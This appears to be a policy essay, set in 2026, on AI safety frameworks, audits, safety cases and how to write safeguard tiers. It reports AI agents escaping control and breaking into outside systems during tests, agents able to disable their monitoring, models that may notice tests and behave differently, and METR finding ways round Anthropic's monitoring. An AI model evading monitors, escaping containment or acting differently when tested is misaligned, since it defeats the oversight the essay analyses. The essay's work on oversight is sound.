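Suppose one developer promises that its model will refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests in a standard test, and the model refuses 93%. Another promises "appropriate safeguards", and its model refuses 80%. Under California law, the first developer has violated its framework and the second probably hasn't, even though the second model complies with dangerous requests almost three times as often.

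If a company expects a 20% chance of missing a 95% target but only a 2% chance of missing an 85% target, it can cut its legal risk by nine-tenths by promising 85%, without changing its safeguards. It could cut the risk further by writing that it "may consider" a step, or by presenting the step as a recommendation for the whole industry.

Identity providers are less able to do this because NIST defines IAL2. SB 53 would work well against a failure like Login.gov's, where the problem was a false claim. It does much less about a weak tier that a company describes truthfully.

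The size of the fine complicates this argument. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered by SB 53's framework rules. A fine too small to make a developer keep an expensive promise is probably also too small to make it drop the promise. Companies may worry more about bad press, or about a court counting hundreds of violations. But those risks also fall mainly on companies that make promises specific enough to break.

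### Who punishes a weak promise?

Publication does help expose weak frameworks, as defenders of these laws can reply. Stelling and colleagues could grade twelve companies only because the companies had published something. But most of the scores were low, and a low score does a company little harm unless somebody who matters to it objects. Many customers wouldn't object, because they would rather have fewer refusals than a stricter tier.

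Insurers should care more, because they would have to pay for the damage, but they may not be able to cover the worst of it. Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit several advocacy groups have brought against five AI companies. An insurer that caps its payout has less reason to study risks of losses far above the cap.

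Content requirements are a better reply, at least in New York. The state can fine a company for failing to publish a compliant framework, and the attorney general could argue that "appropriate safeguards" doesn't describe anything in detail, which would make vagueness a violation. The requirements wouldn't prevent a company from describing poor safeguards in detail.

Both states wrote that the new duties add to existing ones, so a developer that keeps a modest promise can still be sued under other laws for carelessness or deception. California has since brought a case of this kind against OpenAI.

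### Have frameworks got weaker?

Bengio and colleagues reported that most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary in early 2026, so the laws have had little time to change behaviour. Some events since January fit the incentive argument. In February, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the industry, which a company can't violate because they are only recommendations. The same month, OpenAI promised to write its narrower reading of the cyber safeguards rule into its framework.

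OpenAI has also strengthened its safeguards a great deal, but it announced the changes in separate posts and apparently left the Preparedness Framework unchanged. A cautious lawyer might recommend this, although a false claim in a post could still break the law.

None of this is good evidence that the laws caused the changes. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for not making the recommendations binding on itself. It had also loosened parts of its policy in 2024 and 2025, before California could fine anyone for breaking a framework, so further loosening in 2026 isn't surprising. A fairer test would compare companies just above the $500 million revenue line with those just below it. If the law rewards weak promises, specific commitments should disappear faster from the larger companies' frameworks. There may be too few companies near the line for a clear result.

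### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the July break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about both. OpenAI allegedly removed protections from models while testing them, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

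The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

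The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both laws are older than SB 53, which the caption does not cite. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The court order matters far more, because a judge could impose safeguards that OpenAI never promised.

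OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven. Bonta was still publicising the filing on 22 November (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*).

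The two legal claims affect the incentive differently. The nuisance claim is about the danger OpenAI created, so a modest framework would be a poor defence. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people, which again makes it safer to have said less. Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October report that agents inside the company could disable their monitoring. The advocacy groups similarly quote AI executives' warnings about their own products in their suit.

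Candour and strict internal policies can therefore both become evidence against a company. A company that tested dangerous models with no policy would look worse to a judge, so this isn't a reason to drop the case. But courts and prosecutors could reduce the problem by treating prompt, full disclosure as a reason for lighter penalties.

### What an independent auditor would add

Someone with access to a company's private records could check much of what the state laws leave to trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to non-public information. They would look at training, internal use of models, security and how the company makes decisions. They could also read governance records and interview staff, which might show whether OpenAI had its narrow reading of the cyber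 rule in mind before GPT-5.3-Codex passed the cyber tests.

The auditor's choice of criteria matters most for the incentive problem. An auditor who checks a company only against the company's own framework will pass it for following a weak one, just as an assessor of an identity provider has to pass a poor identity check if the standard permits it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare companies with regulations and the industry's best practices as well, and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. A developer would then gain less by promising little, because the audit could still report that its safeguards were worse than its rivals'.

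The proposal has four levels of its own, called AI Assurance Levels. They grade how far readers can rely on an audit, not how dangerous a model is:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice and depends heavily on what the company chooses to provide. The proposal recommends it as a baseline.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information and a view of the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
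- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust, and at Level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

These levels could mislead people in the same way as identity levels. A company with a Level 1 audit could advertise that it had been "independently audited", and many readers would assume that the auditor had checked for deception. Anyone who cites an audit result should therefore state its level. Under the proposal, findings should also lapse when the facts behind them change, which matters because a developer may alter a model or its safeguards within days of an audit.

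Auditors have conflicts of interest too. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a firm that reports serious problems may lose the next contract to a more lenient firm. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer later also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

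The proposal's co-authors include staff of Apollo Research, which tests models, and UL Solutions, which certifies products. Both could get more work if audits became common. The proposal may still be right, and people who do this work know what access it takes, but this interest is a reason to have someone else decide how much auditing to require.

The proposal doesn't settle who should pay for audits, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay its own auditor. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its oversight office. Legislators could extend that charge to cover audits and let the office choose the auditors, so that a developer would pay for the work but couldn't replace a firm for finding too many problems.

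## Should tiers give way to safety arguments?

A tier can replace its list of safeguards with a requirement that the developer argue, with evidence, that its model is safe enough. Anthropic took this approach to future models in February 2026, and OpenAI proposed something similar for training runs in September. The first outside reviews suggest that arguments expose weaknesses a list would miss. But they work only if a competent judge sees the evidence, so some fixed requirements are worth keeping.

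### From "is there a monitor?" to "would it work?"

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan treat a safety case as an argument for deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, so a developer would have to explain why its system was safe enough to train.

Suppose a tier requires a developer to monitor its model. If the tier is a list of requirements, the developer can meet this one by showing an auditor that a monitor is running, even if it covers only half of the model's work. A safety argument would require the developer to defend a claim such as "if the model tries to sabotage our research, we will notice in time to stop it". To do that, the developer would need to show how much of the model's work the monitor covers, how often it misses something, and whether the model could switch it off. Covering half the work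 would probably not be enough.

### Anthropic stops listing future controls

Anthropic's original policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. In its current policy, Anthropic calls lists of controls for future abilities "overly rigid". It prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

For a model that helps people make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For a model that automates AI research, the argument must also cover malicious insiders with the most access, and the controls will probably have to restrain even the chief executive. ASL-3 left out insiders with much less access. A developer that starts from the possible harm will find such an omission harder to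 justify. However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't promise to follow them alone.

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

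Another reason was that Anthropic had hoped to work with governments on the hardest safeguards, but governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. RAND considers its own fifth security level "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for rejecting that option, because the levels would no longer have provided the protection their names implied.

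However, Anthropic's account also contains good evidence for lists of fixed requirements. The company built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests because it had to comply with ASL-3. That requirement gave a growing company a reason to finish the work before a release, and a general duty to make a good safety argument may not have the same effect.

Anthropic partly replaced that pressure with a public roadmap of safety goals, on which it grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it must discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and any noteworthy ways its practices differed from those in the previous report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

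### GovAI's two minds about the rewrite

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, whose assessment was published by the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but later saw it more favourably. Their main concern was that Anthropic, having dropped its commitment to pause, was more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have attracted a lot of scrutiny, but they didn't expect as much for a report that admitted the risk was too high and defended going ahead anyway.

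They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports. Even Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework", because outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

However, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause, and the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival was less careful. They preferred that Anthropic say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

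That is a fair defence of the change, but if nothing follows from a weak argument, the developer has less reason to make a strong one. Nathan Calvin of Encode made the related complaint that the new policy abandons commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a list is out of date, but outsiders then need a way to tell whether the company has used it well.

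### OpenAI asks for an argument before training

OpenAI wrote in its September guidelines that structured safety documentation should be required before "continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". That is a sensible time for the check, because a model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it.

OpenAI's guidelines require the documents to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. Once the training team has written its case, someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

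The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and these rules address that weakness. The veto works like NIST's old low watermark, because the least convinced reviewer decides the result. But the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI, so pressure to keep up with a rival could affect all of them at once.

The guidelines also say that if someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate a safety case, such as a hole in the software that contains the model, a plan to pause every affected run must take effect immediately. They say auditors should have enough access to check the claims. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

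### METR tests Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of a long safety argument. Its case about misaligned models has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" after its models broke into outside systems during tests, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported.

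METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

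An auditor using a checklist would have missed this, because Anthropic had alignment tests, monitoring, code review and containment, and each could have been ticked off. METR asked how much the conclusion depended on each of these, and found that it depended mostly on something else.

The protection that comes from a model's limited capabilities disappears as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance a model has seriously harmful aims, a 1% chance that such a model could carry out lasting sabotage, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would miss the attempt. The overall risk is 0.05% (0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50). If the next model is much more capable and the chance that it could carry out lasting sabotage rises to 40%, the overall risk becomes 2%, which is 40 times higher even though the company has the same safeguards.

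Anthropic's policy allows a safety case to rely heavily on a model's limited capabilities while the risk is merely plausible, so METR hadn't found a breach. But a "low" rating that relies on limited capabilities should come with a warning that it may not apply to the next model.

### Four modest claims make a strong one

Anthropic's argument also has a version of the problem that NIST had with two Level 2 logins. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment which pervades a model's behaviour, and which nobody has discovered, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it:

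- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

Four modest claims can support a strong conclusion if they would be wrong for different reasons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 models trained in some way are badly misaligned, and that each of four kinds of evidence looks reassuring for every sound model and half of the misaligned ones. If the four fail independently, only 1.25 misaligned models on average will look reassuring on all four, and they will make up about 1.5% of the models that do. If all four fail on the same models, 10 misaligned models will look reassuring on all four, and they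 will make up about 11%.

A model that recognises tests could behave well throughout the alignment assessment. The good record of earlier models may have the same weakness, because it presumably depends partly on similar tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that its models may notice tests more often than it believes. In March, METR (2026) had given this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

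A safety argument has an advantage over a list because a reader can see the four claims and ask how they might fail together. A reader given only a tier labeled "alignment measures in place" would not have known to ask this.

### What the reviewers couldn't see

Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But reading about a monitor is a weaker test than attacking it. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

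The internal report included examples, left out of the public one, that made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold details of how to evade its monitoring, since future models might learn them. Even so, a careful reader of the public report would have overrated the safeguards.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the evidence either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had got into real systems. It discovered a fourth in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. That incident had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither organisation knew about it when METR reviewed the sabotage argument for that model in March.

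The need to hand over evidence therefore exposed something that Anthropic's own search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This happened because an outsider was going to look at the records. No list of safeguards would have required it, and the written argument did not require it either.

METR got much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

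In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought exceeding two was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports both versions and adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

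On a checklist, 1.97 is just below 2. The reviewers could report how close the figure was to 2 and how uncertain everyone was about it, which is far more useful for deciding how careful to be.

Readers still couldn't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so the public at least knew that it had to trust METR's judgement.

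### Who decides whether an argument is good enough?

In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must provide arguments and whether those arguments are adequate, but no one has that authority over Anthropic yet.

METR is the closest thing to an outside judge. Starting in October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team and gave up its veto over their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

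Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Ties this close to a client might require an accountant to give up the audit.

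Anthropic's policy deals with part of this objection. Besides banning financial interests, it excludes formal reviewers who have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company, but it doesn't exclude friends or people who share a building.

METR's record so far is better than Gyges's criticism suggests. It publicly called one part of the report inadequate and questioned whether Anthropic was still below a threshold. But in both reviews it agreed that the overall risk was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without stopping anything. A reviewer who concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use would be under far more pressure, and Anthropic could still use the model anyway.

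Arguments also take much more work to judge than lists. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and under its policy the company asks formal external reviewers to comment within 30 days. A company with a large staff can produce a long, persuasive document faster than a small nonprofit can find the weak step in it. An auditor with modest training can check whether a developer requires two-factor login, and a second auditor will usually agree, but experts may disagree about whether a model would behave differently outside its tests.

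A persuasive argument can also excuse a missing control. The claim that Login.gov met the "spirit" of IAL2 failed because the rule required a specific check. If NIST had asked only for a strong argument, GSA could have defended its other checks, and a sympathetic reviewer might have agreed.

### Keeping a minimum under the argument

A hybrid avoids some of these problems. Each tier requires a few controls regardless of what the developer argues, and the developer must then argue that those controls, plus any others it adds, are enough.

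OpenAI's framework already does this in part, and so do the two newer schemes.

| Scheme | Fixed minimum | What the developer must argue | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High tier for biology | Listed security controls | That its misuse safeguards reduce the risk enough | OpenAI sets the pass marks for each release |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | A dissent report, vetoes, and an automatic pause if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time | That alignment training, containment and monitoring make the run safe enough | The people who approve the run all work for OpenAI |
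| Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | That users and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic judges whether a replacement is as strong, and only recommends the argument |

A fixed minimum set of safeguards is most valuable when the safety argument turns out to be wrong. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on its belief that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If the minimum had included live monitoring of internal use, a mistake in that belief would have mattered less, because the monitor would have been running anyway.

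The drawback is that some models will carry safeguards they don't need. Monitoring uses a lot of computing power, and a long list of compulsory controls would bring back the rigidity that Anthropic complained about. The minimum should therefore contain controls that are useful against many kinds of failure and easy for an outsider to verify. Records of what a model did are a good candidate, because reviewers need them to test almost any claim. OpenAI's guidelines require the company to store these records in a form nobody can alter, according to 卜.

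Some minimums can apply to the company itself. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its roadmap goals, or require board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level of capability. An auditor could quickly verify either commitment. Neither would show that a safeguard works, but a company that had committed to a minimum level of staff would find it harder to neglect the roadmap work while it refined its safety argument.

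## How can a tier be written so that weak combinations fail?

A developer can meet a badly written tier and still leave a serious danger uncovered. This happens most easily when the tier requires only a minimum total score across safeguards, because strong protection against one danger can then offset having none against another.

### Six points out of nine

Suppose that a tier covers three threats: misuse by users, theft of the weights, and harmful action by the model itself. Assessors score a developer's safeguards against each threat from 0 to 3, and the developer needs a total of 6. (All the scores, costs and test results for this tier are invented.)

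There are 64 possible sets of scores (4 × 4 × 4), and 20 of them pass.

| Scores, in any order | Passing sets | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Every score 2 or 3 | 8 | 2 or 3 |

So 12 of the 20 passing sets leave at least one threat below 2. A developer that scores 3 on misuse, 3 on theft and 0 on harmful action passes, even though it has nothing to stop a model from sabotaging the company's systems.

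A developer that wants to save money will look at the price of each score, here in millions of dollars.

| Score | Misuse | Theft | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 9 |

The cheapest passing set is (3, 0, 3), at $15 million. It leaves out protection against theft, which costs the most. The misuse safeguards then protect much less than their score of 3 suggests, because a thief can run the stolen model without them.

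LEED, an American rating scheme for green buildings, had a similar problem. Builders collect points for environmental features, and the total determines whether a building is rated Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum. In Scientific American's *LEED Compliance Not Required for Designing Green Buildings*, Auden Schendler of the Aspen Skiing Company complained of "point mongering". A $395 bike rack that nobody used could earn one point, the same as a million-dollar heating system.

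The scheme's owners have since changed the top level. *LEED v5* (Malin and Melton, 2024), reporting on the 2024 draft, explained that 80 points would no longer be enough for Platinum. According to the American Institute of Architects (AIA), a Platinum building now also needs electrification, renewable energy, energy efficiency and low-carbon materials. The electrification credit is worth up to five points, and LEEDuser's *NC-v5 EAc1* says that Platinum requires all five, so points from other credits cannot make up for missing them.

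### A minimum for each threat

The same fix works for the invented tier. If the tier requires at least 2 for each threat, only eight sets pass, and the cheapest is (2, 2, 2), at $20 million. Developers can no longer put all their effort into the threats that are cheapest to address.

The rule costs the thriftiest developer another $5 million. It can also look unfair, since (3, 3, 1) fails with 7 points while (2, 2, 2) passes with 6. But that is the right result if attackers can choose where to attack, because a developer with poor locks is an easy target for a thief even if its filters are very good.

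Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe and awards them up to five stars, already works this way. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) normally requires a five-star car to score 80% in each of four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The organisation calls this the "worst score principle", and uses a weighted average only to choose its best cars of the year.

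It also has backstops for failures that a percentage could hide. A car that scores 80% in every area still loses its fifth star if any part of an occupant's body, such as the head or chest, is rated red in the crash tests. An AI tier could similarly cap the theft score if there were one reliable way to steal the weights, however well the other protections performed.

Euro NCAP does let a car use up to five spare points to make up a shortfall in a neighbouring area, partly because the technologies in neighbouring areas can address similar crashes. Safe driving and crash protection aren't neighbours, so neither can make up for the other. This is a good principle for AI tiers too. Filters that refuse dangerous requests don't keep a thief away from the weights, so a developer shouldn't be able to make up for weak security with strong filters.

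### What a 2 has to stop

A minimum of 2 does little if each developer decides what a 2 means. The tier should therefore specify the type of attacker, their resources and how often they are allowed to succeed.

| Threat | What the safeguards face |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A novice with ordinary accounts and a month to spend |
| Theft | A criminal gang with $1 million and several months |
| Harmful action | A model that knows how its monitors work |

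In this tier, a score of 1 means the attacker succeeds in at most 25% of attempts, a 2 means at most 5%, and a 3 means at most 1%. RAND's security levels and the European rules for logins also specify an attacker, but neither sets a percentage.

Under a list of controls, a developer can pass by installing one that the attacker knows how to beat. A tier that names the attackers to be stopped prevents this. Under NIST's rules, for example, a mailed code can meet IAL2 even when a relative is likely to intercept it. If the level's binding text named a dishonest relative as an attacker, the provider would have to guard against that relative.

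This rule makes assessment more expensive. An auditor can count monitors in an afternoon, but finding out how often a determined novice gets past them takes skilled testers and weeks of work. Developers may also lack the information they need. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments are better placed to estimate what malicious groups can do.

A list of threats can also be incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies they graded scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored 10% or less. Somebody needs the power to add a fourth threat to the tier quickly, without waiting for every developer to agree on how to score it.

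### Two controls with one weakness

Car makers have a rule much like the one that once let two Level 2 logins count as Level 3. ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics in cars, grades safety requirements from A, the least strict, to D. As Azevedo, Parker and colleagues explain in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, so two components built to B can together meet a D requirement (2 + 2 = 4). This usually costs less than building one component to D.

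The levels of two components may be added together only if the components are independent and of different kinds, and the hazard occurs only when both fail. Otherwise, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each component must meet the full original level.

AI tiers should have the same default. Two safeguards with a shared weakness should together earn no more credit than the better one alone, and the developer should have to show that they are independent before getting extra credit. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven ways of making AI systems safe with seven conditions in which they might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of those conditions are shared. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure shared weaknesses, but it gives a reason to test for them.

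Using several AI models may help less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers AI models that write, defend and test software, cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus. They had coding agents write 48 versions of one program using 23 models, and many versions failed in the same ways. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A second monitor bought from another company may therefore still make many of the same mistakes as the first.

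The rule can force a developer to pay for an unfamiliar kind of control when another monitor would be cheaper. Proving that two controls are independent is also hard, and Azevedo and colleagues list it among the difficulties for car designers.

### Testing the whole system

Two developers meet the hypothetical tier on paper, with at least 2 for every threat, but each has a single flaw that defeats two of its controls.

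| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on paper | (3, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 3) |
| Controls | Refusals and a monitor, both against misuse | Locks on the weights, and a monitor that can shut the model down |
| Shared weakness | The same model underlies both, so they miss many of the same requests | One administrator's account controls both |
| Separate tests | Each misses 10% of harmful requests, so the developer claims that 1% get past both (0.10 × 0.10) | Testers can't beat either control while the account is secure |
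| Test of the whole system | 8% get past both | Testers take over the account in 4 of 20 attempts, and can then copy the weights and switch off the monitor |

Both developers now fail. The first developer's misuse score falls from 3 to 1, because 8% is above the 5% limit for a 2. The second can't keep a 2 for theft or for harmful action, because a thief and a misbehaving model could both use the administrator's account.

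The separate tests missed these weaknesses because testers examined each control on its own and assumed that everything around it worked. In a test of the whole system, testers work on the system as it really runs. They are given a goal, such as copying the weights, and choose their own route to it. They should record which controls failed on each attempt as well as whether the attempt succeeded. Otherwise the developer may fix only the last control that failed and leave the shared weakness in place.

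Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on two open models in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They found that, in every comparison precise enough to tell, testing the safeguards separately understated how much got past the whole set.

Whole-system tests need many attempts to show that a system is safe. At 95% confidence, four successes in 20 attempts rule out a true success rate of 5%, but no successes in 20 would still fit a true rate of up to 16%. Bringing that upper limit down to 5% takes more than 70 attempts without a success. That is practical for misuse, where an attempt may take minutes. Nobody can run 70 thefts that each last several months, so the theft score will always depend partly on experts' judgement.

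### Doubtful tests and doubtful substitutes

Developers also need to know when the tier applies. If a capability test is inconclusive, the tier should apply as if the model had crossed the threshold, because otherwise developers would benefit from testing too little.

Caputo and colleagues add a safety buffer so that measurement error doesn't leave a borderline model in the lower tier. They recommend matching the buffer to the likely error and using larger buffers in higher tiers. Suppose the threshold is 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a developer's past tests have understated its models' abilities by up to 15 percentage points. A model should then count as having crossed the threshold unless the test can rule out a success rate above 35%. This rule would catch the model in the earlier example, which could solve 55% of the tasks but scored only 40% because of poor instructions.

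To limit the burden on harmless models, the tier should let a developer move a model back down once better tests show it is clearly below the buffer.

The same rule should cover exemptions. A model that can't act on its own may not need a 2 for harmful action, but the developer should have to show that it can't. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so this rule would have required the safeguards.

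A developer that wants to replace a control should have to show, using the same test, that the substitute stops the same attacker about as often. Suppose the usual control is a monitor, and a developer proposes to cut the model off from the internet instead. Testers could give the model 200 prohibited tasks under each arrangement. If it completes 8 with the monitor and 9 without internet access, the substitute is comparable. If it completes 40 without internet access, the substitute fails five times as often as the monitor and is not comparable.

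This rules out appeals to the "spirit" of a tier, as in the Login.gov case, and goes further than NIST's rules, which set no figure. But somebody has to run the original control to get a result for comparison, and the developer may have wanted a substitute because it couldn't afford the original. A standards body could solve this by publishing reference results for common controls.

### Old controls and new wording

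Attackers learn, so a control that deserved a 2 when the tier's writers scored it may not deserve one a year later. Each control's points should expire on a set date unless testers have tried current attacks on it. NIST marks codes sent by text message as restricted but sets no such date for them.

The date should also move earlier if something important changes. Caputo and colleagues note that a new jailbreaking technique could push a model already on sale into a higher tier. Some companies already test their models' capabilities on a schedule. Stelling and colleagues report that Naver, a Korean technology company, retests every three months or when performance has grown sixfold, and that Microsoft retests at least every six months. Developers could test their safeguards on the same schedule.

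Retesting costs money, and retiring an old method can hurt the people who depend on it. Someone without a passkey may lose access to her benefits on the day texted codes stop qualifying. The tier's writers should therefore announce the date early and make sure a replacement is available before then.

The wording of a tier can also weaken. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of the framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Between February and August 2025, the company dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling in the pace of progress from its threshold for AI research, leaving only the phrase "substantially accelerating". Neither company gave a clear reason.

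Developers should be able to tighten a tier's requirements immediately but have to wait before loosening them. For example, a looser requirement might take effect only after 90 days, and never for a model that was already in testing when the developer published the change. Under this policy, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against the insiders it had just removed from ASL-3's requirements, or use its own procedure for interim measures.

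The waiting period should also apply when a developer announces a new interpretation of an existing rule, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Otherwise a developer could loosen the tier's requirements without changing the text.

Some honest corrections to a rule will have to wait, so a badly worded rule might delay a harmless model for three months. An outside reviewer could shorten the wait if the developer shows that the old wording was a mistake. The developer shouldn't have that power, because it is more likely to decide a rule is mistaken when following the rule would cost it money.

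### Looking for the cheapest pass

A developer should publish the combination of scores it used to meet the tier, just as NIST requires identity providers to disclose each user's pathway. "Meets the tier" could describe any of the eight passing combinations. The developer should instead report, for example, "(3, 2, 2), tested as a whole in October", along with the type of control behind each score and the name of the tester, so that readers can compare developers and notice when a score comes from an old test.

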